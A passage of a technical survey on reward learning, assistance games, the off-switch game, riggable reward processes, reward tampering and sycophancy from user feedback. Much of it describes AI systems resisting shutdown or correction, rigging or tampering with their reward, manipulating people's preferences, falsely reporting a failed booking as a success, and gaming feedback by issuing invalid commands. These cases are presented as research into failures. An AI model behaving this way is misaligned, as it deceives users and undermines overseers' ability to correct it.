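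Regan and Boutilier ask users questions of this type, which they call bound queries. The user says whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its interval, and either answer halves the interval. A user who finds numbers difficult can compare outcomes instead. If the scale runs from 0 to 11, asking whether X is worth at least 5.5 is the same as asking whether she would prefer X to an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

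One way to choose the next question is to ask about the state-action pair with the widest reward interval. Regan and Boutilier's preferred method multiplies each width by how often the minimax regret policy or the adversary's policy uses that pair. Suppose the van ends up once in a thousand trips at a distant place worth between −50 and 50. The first method selects this place immediately, but the second gives it a score of only 100/1,000 = 0.1 and selects X.

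In 20 random processes with 50 unknown rewards each, the second method reached zero regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. The combined width of the intervals was still 68% of its original size, so finding an optimal policy did not require resolving most of the uncertainty about the reward. In a model of allocating computing resources, with 900 state-action pairs, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the pairs. When the maximin policy guided the questions, they covered 68% of the pairs. Regan and Boutilier assume that users answer correctly, so one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward.

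*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* considers bound queries too demanding and instead asks people to compare collections of rewards. To decide between b and c, a program could ask whether one trip to X and one to Y are together worth at least as much as two trips to Z. The answer is yes under R1 (16 against 8) and no under R2 (4 against 8). The program asks only when earlier answers don't settle a comparison, and it can ask fewer questions by waiting until all the actions in a state are ready to compare.

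Users can also volunteer corrections. In the study by Benavent and Zanuttini, the agent shows its minimax regret policy until the user says what it should have done differently, then recomputes the policy with that constraint. In one example, a navigation device recommends the shorter of two roads, but the user wants to see a canyon from the other. If she only tells the device to take the other road, it may switch back as soon as it can. If she also says she hopes to see the canyon, it stays on that road until the canyon.

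Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward function that someone has written by hand and learn a correction g to it:

learned reward = written reward + g.

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward. A person then compares trajectories from that policy with trajectories from a reference policy, which need not be good. The program fits g to these preferences with two penalties. The first keeps g small on pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The second keeps g small on the preferred trajectory in pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, so the program tends to correct a mistake by lowering the reward of the worse trajectory. Both penalties fade over time, in case the written reward isn't overly optimistic.

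Suppose R1 is the true reward, but the written reward gives 12 at Z instead of 4. The program takes action c, but the owner prefers a trip to X. Lowering the written reward at Z from 12 to 7 is enough to make action a the best, although 7 is still wrong.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, controlling vehicles on a motorway and watering tomatoes in a grid. Within the number of preferences they allowed, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in all four tasks. In three, it was well ahead after only two rounds. They simulated the preferences from the true reward, so the tests don't show how well the method works with real people's answers. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, which suggests that the reward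 was still wrong for some behaviour that the preferences hadn't yet covered.

The paper's bound on total regret applies to a variant that sometimes compares two very different undominated policies instead of the trained and reference policies. The experiments did not include this step because finding the undominated policies is intractable when the reward is a neural network. The paper also guarantees that the trained policy ends up at least as good as the reference policy if preferences are error-free and based on regret, but the simulated preferences were noisy and based on return.

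## Acting to find out the reward

An agent that can learn about the reward during a run has to weigh actions that earn reward now against actions that give it information about the reward. We can treat both as one problem by adding the hidden label from the first section, written θ here, to the state. The state becomes a pair (s, θ), of which the agent sees only s. The depot has four states and θ has two possible values, so there are eight pairs.

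All the agent needs to remember about the past is its belief p, the probability of each candidate given everything seen so far. The best attainable return from state s with belief p satisfies

V(s, p) = maxₐ { R̄ₚ(s, a) + γE[V(S′, p′)] },

where R̄ₚ is the mean reward under p, and p′ is the belief after Bayes' rule has taken in whatever the action reveals. If no action reveals anything about the reward, p′ always equals p and this is the ordinary equation for a single process with reward R̄ₚ. Planning once for the mean reward is then optimal, as in the previous section. If some action does reveal something, it may not be.

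### What an answer is worth

Suppose the driver can ask the van's owner which row of the table is true. If R1 and R2 are equally likely, she will hear R1 half the time and take a for 11, and hear R2 half the time and take c for 4, for an average of 7.5. Without asking, the best she can do is 5.5, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 2. A program that plans once for the mean reward never chooses to ask, however small the penalty, because under that reward asking only subtracts the penalty.

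| Probability of R1 | Best return without asking | Average return with the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 0.4 |

The answer is most valuable at a prior of 0.4, which is the adversary's prior from the previous section. Its value there equals the minimax regret of 2.4, because an answer that fully reveals the reward is worth the average regret of the best policy without it.

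An unreliable answer is worth less than a reliable one, and may be worth nothing. With even odds and an owner who is right 80% of the time, the driver averages 6.4, so the answer is worth 0.9. If the owner is right only 60% of the time, hearing "R2" lowers the probability of R1 to 0.4, but option a is still as good as any other. The answer can't improve her choice, so she shouldn't give up any reward to get it.

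How much a driver would pay for an answer also depends on her decision rule. If she follows maximin, she would pay nothing even for a perfect answer, because her worst return is 4 with or without it. If she minimises her largest expected regret, she would pay up to 2.4.

### Assistance games

So far the owner has only answered questions, with a penalty for asking. In an assistance game, the person is a second player with a stake in the outcome. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game by a set of states, separate sets of actions for the human and the robot, transition probabilities that depend on both actions, a set Θ of reward parameters, a starting distribution over states and parameters, and a discount factor. Only the human sees θ at the start. At each step both see the state and choose actions, and both receive the same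 reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot is meant to help satisfy the person's desires, not adopt them as its own. For example, if someone wants coffee in the morning, the robot should aim to get coffee for that person, not for itself.

Games in which two cooperating players have private information are extremely hard to solve in general, and the known algorithms take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information. A hypothetical coordinator sees everything except θ. Before each step, it gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists an action for each possible θ. The coordinator faces a single-agent problem whose hidden state is just the pair (s, θ), and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any pair of policies in the game has an equivalent in this problem. It follows that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and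 the robot's belief.

The reduced problem can still be very large. With three human actions, there are 9 rules to choose from at each step for two candidates and about 3.5 billion for 20. The reduction also assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance, which isn't possible with an ordinary user. Agreement matters because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses, what the robot should infer from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done under other values of θ.

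### Why a helpful person may not act like an expert

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Someone acting alone would make two staples whenever θ is below 1/2. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, and the robot, whose mean estimate of θ is now 0.25, makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they are worth 1, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

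The person should switch to one of each when

1 + 50 ≥ 92(1 − θ),

which means θ ≥ 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the mixed choice is best up to 51/92. So an observer who assumes expert behaviour will misread a person who is trying to be helpful. In this example the benefit of teaching is small when averaged over all values of θ, about 0.27 on a total of 69.

To see whether teaching matters more in a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid. For the first half of each run, a simulated human steered while the robot inferred the reward by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The robot then started from a random place and acted alone. An "expert" human maximised reward during the demonstration. An "instructive" one chose a trajectory τ that maximised

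φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the trajectory's feature totals, φ_θ is the totals that the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η sets the weight on teaching. In one illustrated case, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive human visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and more accurate inferred rewards. Regret was lowest when the robot expected moderately noisy behaviour. If it expects random behaviour it learns nothing, and if it expects perfect behaviour, many rewards predict the same path. The experiment had no human participants, so it shows that teaching would help, not that people do it.

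*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) offers some guidance to a designer who doesn't know whether users will teach. A literal human acts as if she were alone, and a literal robot responds optimally to that behavior. A pedagogic human teaches by responding optimally to the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot expects her to do so. In every game with a shared reward, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. If both start out literal, the human cannot lower the reward by switching to teaching, because teaching is her best response to the literal robot. The robot cannot raise the reward by switching to expect teaching, because it was already responding optimally to the literal human.

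### Learning first or assisting throughout

The more common design has two stages, in which a program infers a reward and then optimises it. In assistance, the program acts while still uncertain about the reward, so it can wait to ask until the answer could change its choice of action. Suppose the program has narrowed the candidates to R1, with probability 0.8, and the version with 13 and 3 for b, with probability 0.2. Action a is best under both, so an answer would not change its choice. After the roadworks, a is still best under R1, but b is better by 1 under the other version. An answer now raises the average return from 11 to 11.2, so the program should ask if asking reduces the return by less than 0.2. A two-stage program that had settled on one version would have no reason to ask.

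An assisting program can also do useful work before it gets an answer. If the owner can't reply until noon, the program can spend the morning loading goods that every destination needs.

Shah's 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, gives another reason not to optimise an inferred reward directly. A robot can infer a person's preferences from the state of a room they have been living in, because they have already arranged it roughly as they like it. But the inferred reward will strongly favour leaving everything as it is. Shah therefore treats the inference as a prior, which the robot revises as it interacts with the person.

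These advantages require planning under uncertainty and a model of how the person acts. If the person's policy is fixed, finding the robot's best response is a single-agent partially observable problem, which can be solved exactly only in small cases. Until recently, studies of assistance games used around ten candidate rewards or fewer.

### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ candidate reward functions. In a version of Minecraft, a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 cells and there are ten block types. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1.

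They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One neural network predicts the block in each cell of the plan, the person's next action, the value of the situation and a good move. A tree search, adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to simulate what would follow from each move. The table shows results with a simulated human on houses outside the training set.

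| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with its best additions | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage comes from what the network learned, not from extra computation when it is used.

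The assistant also needs a realistic simulated human to train with. Simulated humans that maximised reward built much faster than real players and were bad at predicting real players' actions. Those that imitated 18 recorded sessions predicted the actions well but built too slowly. Combining imitation with search did well on both speed and prediction, and Laidlaw and colleagues used this combination for their main comparison. With this partner, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, much as developers fine-tune language models on written examples, built 2.9% of the house and saved the human about 4 actions.

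Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with it than alone. When a player broke one misplaced block, the assistant often removed the others like it. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this game. The assistant also never faces the problem, discussed at length in earlier sections, of a true reward that isn't among its candidates, because the goal is always a house, scored block by block.

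For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating messages as actions and a written task description as the hidden parameter θ. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions, and less incentive to deceive the user, because the judge would have the task description. They haven't built such a system, and it would work only as well as the descriptions and the judge capture what users want.

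Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who have to develop a shared strategy over repeated rounds. In each round the human sees a preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. "Assistance regret" is the gap between the total reward the two earn and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first provably efficient algorithms for this setting. Their guarantee is relative to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward, and they prove that doing better is computationally hard.

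### The off-switch game

If a person's choices carry information about the reward, a robot has a reason to let that person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that doesn't know U, the value of its plan to the human. The robot can carry out the plan without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch the robot off.

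A human who knows U and chooses rationally lets the plan proceed exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Taking averages gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right side is the best the robot can do without the human. The inequality is strict whenever U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the program at the depot is about to take a, and the van goes to Z if the owner overrides it. Compared with going to Z, a is worth 7 more under R1 and 4 less under R2. If the two rewards are equally likely, acting at once is worth 1.5 more than going to Z on average, and waiting for the owner's decision is worth 3.5 more. The difference of 2 is again the value of the answer, because the owner's decision reveals which reward is true.

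The result assumes that the robot is trying to maximise the human's utility, that waiting does not itself reduce that utility, and that the human knows what the plan is worth. The human's decision must also depend on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the robot and the human each know something the other doesn't, the robot may do better not to wait, even if the human is rational. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that an agent might not value learning, as with the maximin driver, and that an agent that does value it might still not learn what people prefer.

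### A person who errs and a prior that is wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. In general, the robot weighs its own uncertainty against the human's errors. If the van's owner makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time under either reward, waiting is worth 3.5(1 − e) − 2e, which exceeds 1.5 only if e is below about 36%. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting and loses something if the human ever errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

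One reply is that overruling a confused person can be what that person would want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Milli and colleagues' result that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human can achieve more by acting on inferred preferences than by obeying orders. Designers also can't secure obedience by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants without making it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of options it has.

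All this relies on the robot's model being right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where it may be wrong. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human says, since it expects at least 2. In 5% of cases the action is actually worth −50, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the other cases can add. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects more from continuing. It can learn about θ from the human's order, but not about the sign error. A prior that gives the true reward no probability has the same effect, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

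Carey instead proposes hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command. The human can then order the safe action and afterwards a shutdown, which earns 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. This requires one small module to be correct instead of the entire prior and reward model. It fails if the robot can avoid the states in which the command works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably fix this. If the reward is large, even a sound robot will shut itself down, and if it exactly offsets what the robot loses by shutting down, the robot will still avoid the button for any small gain.

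### After the robot has learned enough

The incentive to defer also shrinks as the program learns. Suppose the program has watched the owner, who has β = 1/2, make three trips, all by a. The odds in favor of R1 are then about 700 to 1, and waiting for the owner's approval gains at most 0.006. The program should wait only if the owner errs less often than about once in 1,200 decisions.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on LessWrong, argues that a capable agent would anticipate this. It could avoid being switched off, learn what it can by observing people, and then pursue the result on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the possibility, since their model makes the human's decision the only source of information. Telling the agent that human behaviour is uninformative doesn't help, because then it has no reason to defer. If some uncertainty can never be resolved,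 the agent will eventually plan for the mean of the remaining possible rewards, as if its reward were fixed.

This is harmless if the agent has learned the right reward, because it then does what people want without their supervision. But it may converge on a wrong reward and resist correction. The Alignment Forum post *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment* argues that this objection shouldn't count heavily against building agents that are uncertain about their goals, though the approach may have other problems that can't be solved. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains that others give the objection more weight because uncertainty alone doesn't keep an agent correctable once all the evidence is in. Designers still need a learning procedure that reaches the right answer in the limit, and many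 of them want correctable agents because they doubt they can find one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) therefore tries to make an agent accept changes to its goal, whatever that goal is, without first requiring it to pursue the human's utility.

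## When the agent can influence which reward it learns

A learning procedure can also infer the wrong reward because the agent's actions affect the evidence. In an assistance game, those actions can't change the true reward, since θ is fixed before the first step. Many practical systems instead treat whatever a person says, clicks or writes as the reward, and an agent may be able to affect all of these.

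Suppose the program at the depot can ask the van's owner which row of the table is true, and R1 and R2 are equally likely. The owner answers a plain question honestly, so the program averages 7.5, as in the previous section. But if the program asks a leading question, the owner says "R1" every time. A program that treats the reward as a fact about the owner would learn nothing from that answer, because the owner would give it whichever row was true. But if the program's reward is defined as whatever the owner says, it will ask the leading question, take a and count 11 for every trip, although its true average is 5.5.

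### Reward-learning processes

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward and pursue it at the same time. They define a reward-learning process ρ as a rule, like the one in Stuart Armstrong's 2017 post, that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) for every complete history h. The value of a policy π is

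V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h),

where R(h) is the total reward that R assigns to the history. Each history is scored by the reward functions learned in that same history. A policy can therefore raise V in two ways, by earning more under a given R or by producing histories that lead to an R that is easier to satisfy.

Ideally, only the environment would determine the reward. An environment μ specifies how likely each observation is after each action, including what people would say if asked. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but has a prior over the possibilities. Armstrong and colleagues call ρ uninfluenceable if there are probabilities P(R | μ) such that, for every complete history,

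P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The history then matters only as evidence about the environment.

A weaker condition concerns only averages. A process is unriggable if, from any point in a run, the average of the reward functions the agent will end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. With two candidate reward functions, this means the agent can't change its overall probability of learning either one.

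Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Before the agent acts, the average of P(μ | h) over the histories that a policy can produce is just the prior P(μ), because Bayesian learners can't expect their own beliefs to move in a particular direction. Averaging both sides of the equation therefore gives

Σₕ P(h | π) P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ),

and π doesn't appear on the right. The same argument works from any later point in the run.

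### Asking a parent for career advice

The paper's main example is a child choosing between two careers. The child asks one parent, whose answer, "banker" or "doctor", determines which reward function is correct. The banker reward is easier to satisfy and is worth 10 to the child, while the doctor reward is worth 1. The rule for learning the reward from the parent's answer stays the same throughout, and only the child's prior about the parents changes.

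| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

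When the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it by asking either parent. When they are certain to disagree, the child determines the career by choosing which parent to ask, and so asks the mother.

To prove the middle case, suppose the process were uninfluenceable. If the mother says "banker", the child is certain of the banker reward without knowing what the father would have said. So the banker reward must be correct in every environment where the mother would say "banker", including the one where the father would say "doctor". By the same reasoning, the doctor reward must also be correct in that environment. The two rewards can't both be certain there, so no fact about the environment determines the reward.

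The child can't exploit this because, as far as the child knows, neither parent is more likely than the other to say "banker". If the child could overhear the parents' opinions before choosing whom to ask, the process would be riggable.

### Reversing what is learned

Even an unriggable process can lead to perverse behaviour. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss determines which side it plays. Its reward is 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions for white and black without swapping the sides. Each reward function has a probability of 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps them anyway, because it then gets its reward by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

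Unriggable processes do have a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a possibly larger set of environments, that predicts the same observations and gives the same average reward function after every complete history. The two have the same optimal policies. For the child with independent parents, the matching process assigns these rewards, where B is the banker reward and D the doctor reward:

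| Both say "banker" | The parents disagree | Both say "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B − 0.5D | 0.5B + 0.5D | 1.5D − 0.5B |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the first two columns equals B. The match is purely mathematical, since nobody meant the child to be penalised for succeeding as a doctor when both parents say "banker". The theorem also covers the chess example, where the agent in the matching process would still lose on purpose.

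### Losing under every candidate reward

Riggable processes allow a worse failure. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under both functions. The child still asks her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. Yet asking the father is better under each reward function separately, by 10 to 9 for the banker reward and by 1 to 0 for the doctor reward. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that every history the chosen policy can produce is worse, under every candidate reward function, than every history some other policy can produce.

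They prove that an optimal policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. For a riggable process, the optimal policy may or may not do so with the original reward functions. But a process is riggable if and only if those functions can be replaced, in a way that turns each mixture of old functions into the same mixture of new ones, so that the optimal policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

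If the depot program can influence which reward it learns, adding a constant to one candidate reward can change its behaviour. The earlier change added 10 to every payment in R2. If the probability of learning R2 is fixed at 1/2, this adds 5 to the value of every policy, and the program behaves as before. But suppose one leading question makes the owner say "R1" and another makes the owner say "R2". The program originally steers the owner towards R1, which is worth 11, rather than R2, which is worth 4. The change raises the value of R2 to 14, so the program steers the owner towards R2 instead.

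### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues built the career example as a grid of 12 squares and trained agents on it by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west, and the mother two steps east. Taking the money earns 10 under the banker reward, taking the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent reaches determines its reward function. If it reaches neither, its reward function is an equal mixture of the banker and doctor rewards.

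They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, which uses the reward function it would have learned by going straight to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct when calculating true rewards.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own count | True reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
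| Both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, evenly split | asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, evenly split | asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent has learned that the mother always says "banker", but the banker reward counts only once the agent hears her say it. The agent therefore spends four extra turns asking a question whose answer it already knows. Going directly to the money would have been better under both reward functions.

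In the second row, either parent would tell the agent to become a doctor, but the agent does better by its own count if it never asks, because it then takes the money and counts half of the 10.

In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is closer. Half the time the parents agree, and it earns a true average of 5.2. Otherwise it fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3, which brings the overall average to 2.45. This loss depends on the experimenter's choice to treat the mother as right, since an experimenter who trusted the father would have scored the same agent at 5.2. The agent's refusal to ask in the second row is stronger evidence of a fault, because both parents give the same answer in that case and the agent acts against it.

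### Using the reward that would have been learned

The counterfactual agent is one example of a general fix, which is to define the reward by something the agent can't influence. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that was written in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change what that reward was. If it is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. If it is told to maximise the reward the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, forging a message doesn't help, because the forgery doesn't change what that reward would have been.

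Formally, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and sets

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

This depends only on the environment, so the new process is uninfluenceable whatever ρ was. At the depot, π₀ could be the policy of asking the owner the plain question. The program could still ask the leading question, but it would learn nothing from the answer about what the owner would have said to the plain one.

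The repair requires the agent to predict events that never happen, and how well it works depends on the default policy. Suppose the van goes to X, the owner discovers as a result that the loading bay there is dangerous, and the owner then tells the program to avoid X. If the default policy would have kept the van at home, the owner would never have given that order, so the program may ignore it.

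The designer also has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance, precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". What people choose to modify depends on what they have seen, and the agent affects what they see. The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change.

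An algebraic fix avoids using imagined histories by adding a correction to the reward after each action, so that the agent's actions no longer affect the average learned reward function. But the corrections can produce functions such as 1.5R − 0.5R′, which reward the agent for doing badly according to R′.

### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that interfere with the mechanism that computes their reward. Riggable learning closely matches what the paper calls feedback tampering, in which an agent influences the data that train its reward function. In the paper's example, an agent moves objects to a goal area. Its program mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, but visiting the user corrects this. The agent can also change the rewards itself by standing on certain squares. A standard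 agent sets the rewards for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything.

One solution is for the agent to judge future outcomes by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by switching to one that gives higher rewards. But if the agent foresees that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, it still avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it instead plans as though its present function will always guide its actions, it has no reason to avoid or seek the correction. In the example, it gets corrected and gathers diamonds. But such an agent can't prepare for the change, and may spend its first steps moving rocks that it later has to remove.

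Uninfluenceable learning lets the agent prepare. Everitt and colleagues consider the counterfactual method and direct Bayesian learning of the intended reward, as in assistance games. For direct learning, the designer must supply a behavioural model, which the agent can't learn from its own data. The counterfactual method needs only a prediction of how the person would have set the reward function. The agent can learn to make this prediction if the same causes operate in the real and imagined cases. Both methods can take a lot of computation.

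Neither method removes the incentive to gather information. An agent that can't influence which reward it learns may still have an incentive to learn it sooner, and might interrogate the user by force. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent also plan as though its learning process will never change. It then has no reason to stop the user from replacing a learning process that causes trouble.

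### When the person changes

These repairs assume that the correct reward is determined independently of the agent, either by the environment or by what would have happened without the agent. But people's preferences change, and the agent can contribute to the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the reward parameter θ change from step to step, partly in response to the agent's actions. The designer then has to choose whether to judge the agent's behavior by the person's preferences at the start, at the end or at each moment.

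Suppose the van's owner has the preferences in R2, but a single trip to X would permanently change them to those in R1. If each trip is scored by the owner's preferences at the time, the first trip to X earns 0 instead of the 4 available at Z, and each later one earns 11 instead of 4. Over two or more trips, the agent therefore earns more in total by changing the owner's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for deterministic processes with one possible, irreversible change. If the average reward attainable after the change exceeds the best attainable without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

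Shortening the planning horizon prevents some kinds of influence but encourages others. For example, misleading headlines attract clicks at first but reduce readers' trust over time. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click will choose them, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Using the owner's initial preferences removes the direct incentive to change them, but can lock them in. It can even push people towards preferences they don't yet have. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then rates every step at −10.

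One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare resembles the counterfactual repair. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the agent. An agent with this objective gets no credit for helping someone reach better judgement than they would have reached alone, which is much of a tutor's or therapist's job. The agent would also still turn Derek into a poet, since he would have kept the ambition without the assistant.

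*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives for an AI that can influence a person's reward function. The most cautious allows only policies that every reachable reward function rates at least as highly as doing nothing. In the paper's main example, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he opposes now but would welcome afterwards, so this objective allows only doing nothing. All eight objectives either encourage some undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

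The mathematics can't show which changes are legitimate. If the owner comes to prefer X because the customers there turn out to be good, most people would call that a discovery, but they would call it manipulation if the program had lied about the customers at Z. The transition probabilities and payments could be identical in both cases. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral choices shift over time and likewise argues that the right response depends on the cause. Later choices deserve more weight if people are still working out what they think, but not if the variation is random. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that a high rate of satisfied preferences is no evidence that a system respected people's agency, because the system may have shaped what they wanted.

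### Language models trained on user feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited such behaviour. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in small trials liked it, and OpenAI launched it. Users' approval was therefore part of both the training signal and the final check before launch.

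A model influences what reward it learns when its outputs change people's judgement or which of its responses they judge. A model can also become sycophantic without this influence. If raters slightly prefer agreement, a reward model will contain that error from the start, and training will exploit it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such behaviour by training a small language model on ratings from simulated users. When a flight booking failed in a way the user couldn't see, the model learned to say it had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another task, users who took a harmful action enjoyed it at first and rated the later conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. In a therapy task where only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement,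 the model learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else. Adding safety data or filtering out bad conversations helped in some tasks, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the users were simulated, and the descriptions of vulnerable users contained deliberate hints that they were gullible.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the training system originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code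 it hadn't written. These questions prevented unfavourable feedback, much as the gridworld agent's refusal to ask did. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward.

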